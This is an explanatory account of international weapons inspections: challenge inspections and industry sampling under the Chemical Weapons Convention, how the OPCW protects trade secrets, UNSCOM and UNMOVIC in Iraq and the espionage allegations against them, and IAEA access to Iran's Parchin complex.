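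Retaliation is another risk. A state that has just undergone an inspection can request one in return, and the United States has many sites it would not want foreigners to enter. Its 1998 implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The Convention contains no such right, so if the president refused a retaliatory request on this ground, the United States would be in breach.

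The request can also expose intelligence sources. In the workshop's fictional case, the suspicion rested on a plant worker who had talked to a foreign doctor, an intercepted telephone call between two managers, and infrared images of night-time work. Mentioning the call would reveal to the host that someone was listening to its telephones, and if the request mentioned the worker, the host might find and punish him. The requesting state can withhold some details and have its observer pass them to the inspectors in confidence, but the request must include enough to explain the state's concern.

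### Consultation, deterrence and a milder inspection

Article IX also gives governments a less confrontational way to raise a suspicion. It encourages them to consult each other first whenever possible, and a state that receives a formal request for clarification must answer within ten days. The United Kingdom's *Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) reports that Britain had sent written questions to several states about gaps in their declarations. For example, a state might have declared making more of a chemical agent than it had put into weapons, without explaining what happened to the rest.

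Most of these states replied in writing and then met British officials. Some corrected their declarations, and some invited the British to visit the facility in question. Britain kept the exchanges informal and confidential. In some cases it could not obtain complete assurance, because accurate records of past activities no longer existed.

These consultations partly explain why the right to challenge has gone unused, and they resolved some concerns that an inspection would have made public. But they depend on the other state's cooperation, so they are much less useful when a state is hiding a weapons programme than when an honest state has made a mistake or kept poor records. Britain accepted this limit and said it would request a challenge inspection without consulting first if a concern was serious and urgent enough.

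Developed and developing countries have disagreed about whether a state must seek consultation before requesting a challenge inspection. Many developing countries regarded such an inspection as a last resort, and India compared it to entering another person's house, which should never become routine. Asada considers the developed countries legally correct that consultation is optional, because Article IX encourages it "without prejudice to the right" to request an inspection.

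Britain also argued that regular use would strengthen deterrence. A violator that expects inspections has to spend more on concealment and may have to interrupt its work. The opposing view is that the right to request an inspection can deter even if nobody uses it, since the first request could name any violator's site. Non-use alone does not show which view is right, because perfect deterrence would also produce no requests. But when governments repeatedly make public accusations and then request no inspection, a violator has reason to doubt that they ever will.

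Some proposals would have made requesting an inspection less confrontational. In 1989 Britain suggested an "ad hoc" inspection that any state could request, without alleging a violation, to check whether a site contained anything that was prohibited or should be declared. Developing countries objected that it was too similar to a challenge inspection and would bring more inspectors to their factories. In 2000 South Africa proposed a technical inspection midway between a routine inspection and a challenge inspection. By then the IAEA had adopted a comparable measure, complementary access, which involves no accusation.

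Asada thought that the OPCW could reach a similar result without amending the Convention. A state could request a challenge inspection of a friendly country over a minor technical question, and others might follow until the practice lost its stigma. This would give inspectors experience with a full-sized team. But the workshop participants warned that a challenge over something trivial could damage the Convention as much as never using the right to request one.

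The choice became more pressing in Syria, which had joined the Convention in 2013. On 14 April 2018 the United States and its allies launched airstrikes against Syrian sites in response to a chemical attack in Douma a week earlier. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions their choice of one of the targets.

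In principle, an inspection could have started before the strikes. If the allies had made their request on 8 April and the team had arrived 12 hours later, Syria would have had to give access by 13 April. The 84-hour inspection period would then have run until about 16 April. Syria could have obstructed the team or moved material during the five days before access, but the inspectors would have had a chance to examine the suspected sites before the strikes destroyed evidence there.

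## Samples, records and trade secrets in chemical plant inspections

No state has requested a challenge inspection, but OPCW inspectors regularly visit commercial chemical plants without any accusation against the owner. Their most important task is to confirm that the plant has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve agents, and especially that it is not making them. The company wants them to do this without learning its recipes.

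### Which plants the OPCW inspects

The UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for British firms, lists the thresholds and time limits for four classes of plant.

| Class | Which plants are liable | Notice | Longest inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any declared production facility | 24 hours before inspectors reach the country | No limit |
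| Schedule 2 | Those that make, process or use more than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours before they reach the plant | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Those that make more than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours before they reach the plant | 24 hours |
| Other chemical production | Those that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals | 120 hours before they reach the plant | 24 hours |

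The last class exists because a plant that makes no listed chemicals may have equipment that could produce them. The OPCW pays particular attention to products containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons.

At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors must also confirm that the declared quantities are right and that nobody has diverted the chemical to weapons. A Schedule 3 plant declares its output only as a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, which already protects some commercial information.

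The OPCW chooses Schedule 2 plants according to the risk they pose. It selects Schedule 3 and other plants by a random draw, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each site. The Convention limits the combined number of Schedule 3 and other plant inspections in a country to three a year plus 5 percent of its declared sites of these types, with a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites can therefore receive 8 inspections a year, so an average site has about an 8 percent chance of being inspected. With 1,000 sites, the chance falls to 2 percent, or about one inspection every 50 years. A company that cheated in a country with a large industry could expect to go a long time without an inspection, unless its declaration made the OPCW more likely to choose it.

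India appears to have reached the maximum at least twice. Inspectors made 20 visits to Schedule 3 and other plants in India in 2014 and again in 2017, according to *Verification*, a paper from the country's national authority, NACWC. India received 22 industry inspections of all kinds in 2023 and 383 between 1997 and June 2024. Britain receives about ten a year. Worldwide, inspectors had visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites by June 2014, according to the OPCW's *Three Types of Inspections*.

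### A visit to a Schedule 2 plant

In Britain, two to four inspectors usually arrive at an airport, where officials check their sealed equipment against the OPCW's approved list before accompanying them to the plant. The inspectors know little about the plant's manufacturing process because the company does not have to declare it, so a manager begins with a briefing of up to three hours. The company also provides a room that the inspectors lock and seal whenever they leave, to protect their computers and the company's papers.

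On the plant tour, inspectors ask to see control rooms, pilot plants and warehouses, as well as first-aid rooms, fire stations and security offices. The UK National Authority tells companies to expect questions about vapour detectors, air filters, fences, corrosion-resistant reactors and the medicines kept on site. These precautions can be clues to what a plant handles. If a factory that said it made ink kept nerve agent antidotes in its first-aid room, for example, inspectors would have reason to question its account, and they would not need to learn anything about the ink to do so.

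They then check the declaration against the company's records. Suppose the factory uses thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical that is a raw material for both ink and mustard gas. It began the year with 6 tonnes, bought 40, used 37 and disposed of 1 tonne as waste. It should have this much left:

6 + 40 − 37 − 1 = 8 tonnes

An ink manufacturer might declare that it used 37 tonnes of a chemical and has 8 tonnes left. If its tanks hold only 7.5 tonnes, inspectors look for the missing half tonne in delivery notes, batch records and waste reports. They can also compare the 37 tonnes with the amount of ink produced, in case the company has overstated its use of the chemical to hide a diversion. This comparison is the best check on the declaration, but it is also one of the more revealing ones for the company because the ratio of raw material to product is part of the recipe.

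A company can protect information unrelated to the inspection with the managed access measures used in challenge inspections, such as editing documents before inspectors read them. The UK National Authority advises firms to do this sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more requests. During staff interviews, government representatives can object to a question as irrelevant. If the lead inspector insists it is relevant, the team puts the question in writing, and its report may record a refusal to answer. At Schedule 3 and other plants, inspectors need the host's agreement to see any records.

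The team gives the host its preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing the inspection. The company can review a draft, correct errors and ask for sensitive business information to be removed. British officials then check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives and are not taking documents without the company's consent.

The final report grades disagreements by seriousness. For a small error, such as an outdated company name, inspectors recommend a correction in the next declaration. If the company has failed to declare a plant or has badly misstated its production, they record an "issue requiring further attention", and the state usually has to submit a corrected declaration. In very rare cases, they record an "uncertainty" because missing records or restricted access prevented them from ruling out diversion or Schedule 1 production. A company can therefore withhold a document,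 but it risks this finding if the inspectors needed it. If the state cannot resolve the uncertainty, the director general must inform the Executive Council, and in Britain the company could face prosecution.

### What a sample can reveal

Records can be forged, so inspectors sometimes test the chemicals in a plant's pipes. The OPCW introduced sampling at Schedule 2 plants gradually, with an 18-month trial. Between September 2006 and March 2008, inspectors took samples during 13 inspections in 13 countries, according to the OPCW's *Report on Schedule 2 Sampling and Analysis Start-Up Period* (2008). The number of inspections with sampling had reached 68 by July 2014, according to the head of the OPCW's laboratory, Gregg (2014), in *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The average after the trial was therefore about nine a year.

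The OPCW gives priority to plants that could most easily switch to weapons work, according to OPCW (2016). These include plants that work in batches rather than continuously, and plants that make several products with the same equipment.

Plant staff take the sample while inspectors watch. It may be a finished product, an intermediate, waste, or a wipe from inside a reactor. A poster from the OPCW laboratory describes how inspectors divide it into eight portions: one for the host, two for analysis on site, and five held in reserve for outside laboratories.

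The main instrument combines a gas chromatograph with a mass spectrometer. It works in three steps:

1. The chromatograph heats about a millionth of a litre of the prepared sample into vapour, and a gas carries it through a long, thin tube. Different compounds pass through at different speeds and emerge at different times. Each one appears as a peak on a graph.
2. The mass spectrometer breaks the molecules of each compound into electrically charged fragments and measures their masses. The pattern of fragments, called a spectrum, serves as a fingerprint.
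3. Software compares each spectrum with a library of known ones and scores the match.

Gregg illustrated the method with two closely related nerve agents. Their largest fragments had the same masses, but small differences in the rest of their spectra distinguished them, and each scored 97 out of 100 against its library entry. They also emerged about 40 seconds apart.

The instrument can detect a chemical at about one part per million even if the analyst does not know what to look for. This is useful to inspectors but alarming to a company, because the sample also contains the company's solvents, intermediates and by-products.

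### How the software hides the rest

Before the Convention entered into force, the possible loss of confidential business information was "a critical issue" for the United States and many other countries, according to the US standards agency NIST. At the time, an analyst had to study the data in detail to find a chemical agent, and would see the plant's other chemicals in the process. In 1995 Steve Stein of NIST began developing a program, now called AMDIS, that could search the data automatically. Mallard, Stein and Toropov write that, to protect sensitive information, they designed it to work without an analyst's input.

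AMDIS first separates compounds that emerge from the tube at nearly the same time. Fragments whose signals rise and fall together probably come from the same compound, so the program groups them into one spectrum. It then compares each spectrum with the OPCW Central Analytical Database, a library of chemicals relevant to the Convention. In restricted mode, it shows the analyst only the matches.

| | Open mode | Restricted mode |
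|---|---|---|
| Libraries | The OPCW's, plus large general ones | The OPCW's only |
| What the analyst sees | All peaks and their spectra | Chemicals that match the OPCW library |
| A peak with no match | The analyst can investigate it | The analyst does not see it |
| Main danger | The company's process becomes visible | A listed chemical missing from the library goes unnoticed |

The host chooses the mode, since the Convention lets it limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. After the trial, the OPCW reported that its equipment worked in both "open" and "blind" mode. Inspectors have thus used this kind of filter at working factories, while information barriers for nuclear warheads remain experimental. But according to the poster from the OPCW laboratory, restricted mode, which some companies require, may keep analysts from fully identifying what is in a sample.

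The mass spectrometer still measures everything in the sample, and only the software keeps the analyst from seeing it. The company therefore has to trust the software, and the British check on erased hard drives matters as much as the choice of mode.

The choice of instrument also affects how well trade secrets are protected. Gregg listed portable infrared, Raman and mass spectrometry devices that were faster and easier to use than the main instrument but were not set up for restricted mode. For ricin and saxitoxin, two Schedule 1 toxins that the main instrument cannot analyse, inspectors had disposable kits similar to pregnancy tests. These kits protect trade secrets well because each one tests for a single substance.

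Some governments remained wary of sampling even with the filter. In a leaked cable from October 2008, published in Scoop's *Cablegate*, the US government called sampling an "intrusive tool" and wanted inspectors to give a reason before using it at a Schedule 2 plant. This is hard to reconcile with the Convention, under which sampling "shall be undertaken" at such plants to check for undeclared listed chemicals. Requiring a reason would also make sampling more confrontational, because inspectors would have to explain their suspicions instead of sampling as a routine step that accuses nobody.

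### False alarms and missing entries

A false alarm could lead governments to accuse an innocent country of making chemical weapons. Suppose a sample contains 200 harmless compounds and the software wrongly matches one in every 10,000 such compounds to a library entry. The chance of at least one false match in the sample is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^200 ≈ 2 percent

With nine sampling missions a year and five samples on each, the OPCW would get about one false alarm a year. The library helps reduce this number because it also records when each chemical should emerge from the tube. If only one in 50 falsely matched chemicals emerged at the right time, the OPCW would get about one false alarm every 55 years.

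These error rates are invented, but false positives are a real problem. Mallard examined them for OPCW inspections in *Possible False Positive Identifications in Gas Chromatography/Mass Spectrometry (GC/MS) Analysis*, and the OPCW, in its report template, asks inspectors to list any false positives and explain how they ruled them out. In restricted mode, the company may have to choose between leaving the suspicion unresolved and letting the analyst see more of the data.

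If a result remains in doubt, the OPCW can send reserve portions of the sample to at least two of its designated laboratories, of which there were 21 in 17 countries in May 2014. For Schedule 3 and other plants, the host must agree first. Outside analysis is more reliable, but it means that a sample of the company's product leaves the site, possibly for a country where its competitors operate. The OPCW must account for the samples, and the laboratories must return any unused material to it.

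The opposite error, missing a listed chemical that is present, is harder to notice. In 2014 the library covered about 5,000 listed chemicals, but it cannot include every one because some entries in the schedules describe families of related compounds. If a plant made a compound missing from the library, restricted mode would show nothing. Open mode would show an unexplained peak, which an analyst could compare with general libraries or ask the company to explain.

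Enlarging the library reduces this risk. The OPCW's scientific advisers have also recommended collecting data on relevant chemicals that are not on the schedules, according to an OPCW progress report. But each added chemical with civil uses lets restricted mode reveal a little more about legitimate factories. A group of experts evaluates proposed data in consultation with the advisers, under procedures set out by OPCW (2024). The Executive Council approves new entries, so member states control what restricted mode can report.

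### The Confidentiality Annex

Once information leaves the plant, its protection depends mainly on the Convention's Confidentiality Annex. The state that supplies information can designate it as confidential, and the OPCW assigns it a level of sensitivity. An inspection report template in OPCW (2015) can be marked Highly Protected, Protected, Restricted or Unclassified. In Britain, the company agrees to the preliminary report's classification before the inspectors leave.

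Under the annex, staff may see confidential information only if they need it for their work. Each job description specifies what its holder may see, and the OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities there. Inspectors may not record information they learn by chance that is unrelated to compliance. They sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave the OPCW, although the annex's general ban on disclosure has no time limit.

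The OPCW stores information securely at its headquarters, but it can lock up plans and photographs needed only for one plant at that plant. As far as possible, it must keep its files in a form that does not directly identify the facility they cover.

On request, the OPCW gives any member state a list of declared Schedule 2 sites, with their owners, locations, main activities and chemicals. The list leaves out quantities and production capacity, which would probably interest a competitor more. Each recipient must protect the information according to its classification, but the OPCW has to rely on that government to do so.

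If a state alleges a breach, the director general must investigate promptly. He can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a state and the organisation. The annex exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches by its staff, so a company that lost a valuable secret could not expect compensation from the organisation. National law may offer some deterrent. In Britain, unauthorised disclosure of information obtained under the Chemical Weapons Act is a crime.

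The best-known threats to the OPCW's secrets have involved its investigations of chemical attacks. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught and expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who were near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into wireless networks. In 2019 internal documents leaked from the OPCW's investigation of the attack in Douma. An inquiry concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality. Both had already left the organisation, so it could not dismiss them. Neither case concerned a factory's trade secrets, but an intruder in the OPCW's network might have found those too.

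The chemical industry did not turn against the Convention over trade secrets. The main American trade association supported ratification in 1997, after advising the negotiators for years. The UK National Authority reports that inspections in Britain mostly finish without incident or unresolved issues, though this is the government's account, not the companies'. Some firms still insisted on restricted mode well over a decade after OPCW industry inspections began, which suggests they accepted inspections partly because they could limit what inspectors learned.

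## Sensitive sites and espionage in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Companies could limit what OPCW inspectors learned because their governments had helped negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention and joined it voluntarily. Iraq had no such choice after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In Resolution 687, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range over 150 km. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the chemical, biological and missile work, and an IAEA Action Team handled the nuclear work.

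UNSCOM's inspectors had wider rights in Iraq than any treaty gives inspectors. UNSCOM listed these rights in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996). Its inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, copy any relevant record, interview people, and take photographs from the ground or the air. Formally, Iraq had no right even to the five days that a host can have before a challenge inspection.

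Iraq resisted inspections from the start. In June 1991, according to a United Nations chronology, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from vehicles carrying calutrons, machines that use magnets to separate uranium isotopes. Inspectors later supervised the equipment's destruction.

### Why inspectors wanted to see the president's guards

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industry, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed UNSCOM a large collection of weapons documents that it had hidden on a chicken farm. It admitted that officers of the Special Republican Guard, which protected the president, had looked after the documents since 1991, but it blamed Kamel alone for the concealment.

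UNSCOM suspected a larger organisation and began inspecting the security services in March 1996. This made it much harder to carry out inspections without exposing unrelated state secrets, because a barracks that held missile records might also hold the plans for protecting Saddam from a coup.

In June Iraq refused UNSCOM entry to four of six sites, most of them belonging to the Special Republican Guard and the Republican Guard. According to the United Nations' *Report by the Chief Inspector of UNSCOM 150 on the helicopter incident* (1996), an Iraqi pilot on board UNSCOM's helicopter also forbade flying over one site because it was sensitive. The Security Council demanded immediate access and sent UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, to Baghdad.

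### The 1996 procedure

On 22 June Ekéus and Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, signed a joint statement in which Iraq again promised immediate access to all sites and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns. Ekéus also issued a procedure, known as the modalities, for sites that Iraq called sensitive. Inspectors would wait outside until a senior Iraqi official arrived, and then no more than four inspectors would go in.

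The limit on the number of inspectors also slowed inspections. If a compound had 60 rooms and a pair of inspectors needed ten minutes for each, 20 pairs would take half an hour. Two pairs would take five hours, during which the host could move papers from unchecked rooms into rooms the inspectors had already checked.

According to a declassified US Department of Defense note, *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities?*, Ekéus believed he had no other way to make Iraq comply. He argued that the procedure committed Iraq to allowing inspections at any site. He later told the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, that the procedure "implied some delay of access" but guaranteed that the inspections would take place. The United States and other allies complained that the procedure was a concession, according to The Washington Institute.

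The procedure's main weakness was that Iraq decided which sites were sensitive. Ekéus had expected very few, but Iraq named five entire organisations: its general intelligence service, two security services, the Special Republican Guard and the Republican Guard. The Irish Times' *Iraq, US disagree on terms* reported a later dispute in which the United States counted 63 sites that Saddam had put off limits. Iraq's foreign minister claimed that UNSCOM had agreed to avoid such places. In the joint statement, however, Iraq had promised access to every site the inspectors wished to see.

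### What inspectors saw while they waited

Iraq broke the agreement within a month. Chief inspector Nikita Smidovich said his team had entered one sensitive site but could not approach another, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Bars U.N. Arms Experts From Entering ‘Sensitive Site’*. Iraqi officials stopped the team on the road on 16 and 18 July, saying the route passed through "presidential areas". Ekéus ended the mission, and Aziz then offered a visit, which took place on 21 July.

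Five days after the first attempt, inspectors found a Special Republican Guard site used for transport and communications. Iraqi officials acknowledged that vehicle movements nearby could have looked suspicious, but said the vehicles had been carrying concrete pillars the size and shape of Scud missiles. The inspectors asked when Iraq had moved the pillars and where they were now, because the visit alone could not confirm this account.

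In September 1997 inspectors waiting outside another sensitive site filmed guards moving files, burning papers and emptying ash into a nearby river. The film was good evidence that the delay allowed Iraq to destroy documents, but it could not show whether the papers concerned weapons or the president's security.

That December, Ekéus's successor, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, obtained a change allowing more than four inspectors into larger sites. Disputes continued, and on 9 December 1998 Iraq denied a team full access to offices of the ruling Baath Party. Three days later, an Iraqi official said that the same team had inspected a sensitive site in Baghdad without incident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors Resume Work at Iraqi Sites* (1998).

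### Diplomats at the presidential sites

Iraq let no inspectors into its presidential sites until early 1998. *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites* (Diamond and Leklem) recounts how UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan went to Baghdad and negotiated access when an American-led attack was possibly only days away. The memorandum he and Aziz signed on 23 February covered eight sites (Annan, 1998, *Letter dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General*). Senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors at those sites, while UNSCOM's usual procedures would apply everywhere else.

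The detailed rules in *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998) required at least two diplomats on each team. The diplomats would observe and report, but UNSCOM and the IAEA would choose when to visit and how much notice to give. Iraq could comment before inspectors entered a particular building, and the team would then decide what to do.

Twenty diplomats and more than 70 experts made the first visits between 26 March and 2 April. Annan (1998), in *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General*, forwarded two accounts of the visits, one by the head of the diplomats and one by Charles Duelfer, the American who led the experts. The inspectors briefly visited about 1,000 buildings on seven days. If each of the three entry teams had stayed together and worked ten hours a day, it would have had about 13 minutes per building, including travel.

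The inspectors found no prohibited material and almost nothing else. The sites outside Baghdad had no documents or computers. Iraq said it had emptied the buildings because it expected an attack. Duelfer pointed out that the mission was a survey rather than a search, and that Iraq had had more than a month to prepare. The inspectors agreed on more precise boundaries and learned the general purpose of most buildings, which would have helped them plan a surprise visit.

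The diplomats settled some misunderstandings and generally did not get in the way, but Duelfer complained that a few had argued Iraq's side against the experts. Iraq also insisted that inspectors could enter a building only with a diplomat present, although the rules did not require this. A surprise inspection by several small groups would therefore have needed several diplomats, and bringing them to Baghdad could have alerted Iraq.

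Iraq objected most strongly to aerial photography and satellite positioning equipment. Inspectors needed the photographs and this equipment to match buildings to maps, but precise coordinates and photographs would also help someone planning an air strike. When Iraqi officials raised concerns about confidentiality, the experts replied that the information was "totally safe in the hands of UNSCOM".

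The two sides never settled how long access would last. Aita (1998) reports in *Annan* that Kofi Annan said inspectors could keep returning. Iraq's oil minister, however, told Duelfer that Iraq had agreed only to visits for a limited period. In December 1998 UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. UN weapons inspections did not resume for almost four years.

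### The spying allegations

Iraq accused the United States of using UNSCOM to gather military intelligence as early as September 1996. Ekéus rejected the charge as baseless, but in January 1999 American newspapers reported that much of it was true.

Citing American and UN officials, Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that UN inspectors had secretly installed equipment to intercept the coded radio messages of Saddam's closest security forces. The United States had monitored the messages intermittently for nearly three years. UNSCOM had reason to listen because these forces were suspected of moving weapons documents to keep them from inspectors. But the messages could also help a foreign government find or overthrow Saddam.

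The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges* summarises a Wall Street Journal account that in 1998 a US device sent intercepted messages by satellite to the National Security Agency, which passed only some of them back to UNSCOM. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had resigned that August, also said Washington had taken over the eavesdropping for its own purposes.

*'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials admitted receiving intelligence from the inspections but called it a by-product, and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam. In a Boston Globe quotation reproduced by the Institute for Public Accuracy, Butler said, "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not."

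A second allegation was more serious because it involved deceiving UNSCOM itself. Gellman (1999) reported in March that American intelligence services had also placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in UN teams without UNSCOM's knowledge. His sources were US government employees and classified documents. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the White House acknowledged collecting intelligence but would not comment on whether it had done so without UNSCOM's knowledge. A spokesman insisted that everything it did was meant to help UNSCOM uncover hidden weapons.

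Several points remain disputed:

- **How much UN leaders knew.** Newspapers reported that Annan had convincing evidence of the spying, but he reportedly told his staff that he knew nothing of it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?*.
- **Whether the intelligence guided the bombing.** The Arms Control Association cited reports that it had helped the United States choose targets in December 1998. One of the main targets was a place where Saddam slept. This fits the reports, but American planners could have learned of it in other ways.
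- **Whether spying caused Iraq's obstruction.** It cannot explain the early years, since Iraq was hiding weapons documents long before the reported eavesdropping began. But it gave Iraq a legitimate reason to resist later inspections, much like the one Iran would give for withholding information that could help an attacker.

### A successor with its own staff

UNSCOM had depended heavily on a few governments, partly because the Security Council expected its work to take only about a year. In 1999 a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. That December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, became UNMOVIC's chairman. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons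 Learned* compares the two bodies.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Lent and paid by governments | Employed by the UN |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors, none for the rest | Several weeks for everyone |
| Equipment | Largely on loan from governments | Mostly its own |
| Satellite images | Almost all from governments | Commercial images, with some help from governments |
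| Intelligence | No strict one-way rule | Governments could supply it but received none in return |

Only Blix and one office could receive intelligence from governments, and UNMOVIC gave none back. This made it harder for a government to use the inspectorate to collect intelligence, but UNMOVIC acknowledged that the one-way rule may have discouraged some governments from sharing what they knew. A government that receives no feedback cannot learn whether its tip was right. Under the old system, many countries had also lent their best experts free of charge, a benefit that UNMOVIC gave up.

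Spying was still possible after the reforms. An inspector on a UN contract could secretly work for a government, and UNMOVIC still used an American U-2 spy plane. The inspectorates chose encryption supplied by a member state, mainly to stop Iraq from listening, and accepted that countries with the best code-breakers might be able to read the messages.

UNMOVIC admitted that both inspectorates had struggled to keep track of documents, and that some had been lost, misplaced or stolen. After the Security Council closed UNMOVIC in 2007, the archive contained intelligence supplied in confidence and the names of companies that had sold Iraq equipment. Security Council Report, a research organisation in New York, listed how to handle this material among the questions the Council had to settle.

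### Resolution 1441

UNMOVIC could not enter Iraq until the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441 in November 2002, as another war approached. The resolution ended the special arrangements for presidential sites. Inspectors could also interview Iraqis without officials present and freeze a site so that nobody could move anything in or out (USINFO, 2002). Blix said Iraq had accepted unrestricted access (Fox News, *Iraq OKs Searches of 'Special' Sites*).

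On 3 December 2002 inspectors entered the Sijood palace in Baghdad, one of the eight sites in the 1998 memorandum, after waiting only a few minutes. By 18 March 2003, two days before the American-led invasion began, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including palaces and Republican Guard facilities. Inspectors found that Iraq had worked on prohibited missiles during their absence, but found no stockpile of chemical or biological weapons.

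Duelfer later led the American search of occupied Iraq and concluded that Iraq had itself destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Some of the sites Iraq had closed to inspectors may therefore have held only the state secrets it said it was protecting. But UNSCOM had good reason to doubt Iraq's explanation in 1996, because it had just learned that the president's guards had hidden weapons documents for four years.

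## Parchin: inspecting an Iranian military site

The inspectors who returned to Iraq in 2002 could enter military sites because the Security Council had ordered Iraq to admit them. In Iran, the IAEA had to negotiate for access to Parchin, a military complex about 30 km southeast of Tehran where Iran develops and makes conventional munitions and explosives. Inspectors visited parts of the complex twice in 2005. The agency later asked to visit a different building there, but its director general did not enter it until September 2015, more than three and a half years after the first request.

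### The suspected explosives chamber

An implosion bomb uses high explosives to squeeze a core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium until it can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Designers can test the explosives without causing a nuclear explosion by replacing the core with another heavy metal, such as tungsten or natural uranium. High-speed cameras or X-ray flashes record how evenly the blast compresses the metal. Physicists call this kind of test a hydrodynamic experiment because metal under such pressure flows like a liquid.

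IAEA (2011) set out evidence, much of it from member states, that Iran had built a chamber for these experiments at Parchin. Iran had reportedly installed a large cylinder there in 2000 and put up a building around it. The chamber could contain the detonation of up to 70 kg of high explosives. Western intelligence agencies gave its size as about 18.8 by 4.6 metres, according to Open Briefing's *Recent nuclear related developments at PMC Iran*. Some of the chamber's features matched those in a publication by a foreign expert who had worked in another country's nuclear weapons programme and gone to Iran in about 1996. Iran confirmed his stay but said he had worked on nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds formed in explosions.

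A chamber of this kind keeps the debris inside, and an experiment with tungsten leaves no uranium. So inspectors might find no uranium in the building even if Iran had tested weapon components there.

Some experts doubted that the chamber had served this purpose. SIPRI's *The International Atomic Energy Agency and Parchin* called Iran's conduct at the site provocative but questioned the allegation's technical credibility. SIPRI (2015) pointed out that the IAEA had identified Marivan, some 500 km away, as the site of a set of reported explosive experiments but had not alleged that Iran used a chamber for them.

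### Did the IAEA have a right to enter?

Iran had not declared Parchin as a nuclear site. In December 2004, diplomats said the IAEA had no legal authority to go there, according to Dawn's *UN inspectors seek access to Iran's military complex*. Iran was then voluntarily applying the Additional Protocol, which allows some access beyond declared sites, but the IAEA listed its visits to Parchin separately, as "transparency visits". In September 2005 the agency's Board urged Iran to accept measures that "extend beyond the formal requirements" of its agreements, including access to some military workshops. This wording supported Iran's claim that it was letting inspectors in as a favour.

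In 2008, Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, explained that such measures bind a state only if the Security Council backs them. He argued that they must cover military sites, under managed access if necessary, because the armed forces would probably take part in any weapons programme.

In June 2010 the Council ordered Iran to give the IAEA access without delay to all the sites, equipment, people and documents the agency requested. This formally gave the IAEA nearly the same rights inspectors had in Iraq. Iran did not accept that it had to comply. In a 2012 note published by the IAEA, Iran quoted the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, on the difference between legal obligations and voluntary steps to build confidence.

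Another dispute was over what the agency could investigate. Iran's safeguards agreement has the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Arms Control Law's *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* (2012) argued that the director general went beyond this when he also assessed whether Iran had undeclared material and activities. The Board had long taken the opposite view. But explosive tests were harder for the agency to justify investigating, because a test with tungsten involves no nuclear material. The Security Council's order was a firmer basis for entering Parchin, since it covered any site the IAEA requested.

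### The visits of 2005

In October 2004 the IAEA proposed terms for a visit that would meet Iran's security concerns, and in January 2005 Iran agreed to a visit. Goldschmidt (2005) described it to the Board in *Statement by Deputy Director General Goldschmidt*. The agency had identified four areas of potential interest, and Iran let it choose one. Iran also asked the inspectors to keep the number of buildings small, so they picked five. They moved freely in and around those buildings, took environmental samples and saw no relevant equipment.

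During the visit, the inspectors asked to see another area before the end of February. Iran replied on 27 February that it had met their expectations and that there was "no justification for any additional visit". An Iranian statement reproduced by Iran Watch stressed that the visit had been voluntary and that the agency had chosen the zone.

Iran changed its mind that autumn, when it faced a possible referral to the Security Council. On 1 November it gave inspectors access to the buildings they had asked to see, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005). The new head of safeguards, Olli Heinonen, went with two other inspectors, who took the swipe samples themselves (Dawn's *UN inspectors visit Iranian site* (2005)). The agency later reported that it had seen nothing unusual in the buildings and that the samples had shown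 no sign of nuclear material, according to a text published by the Acronym Institute.

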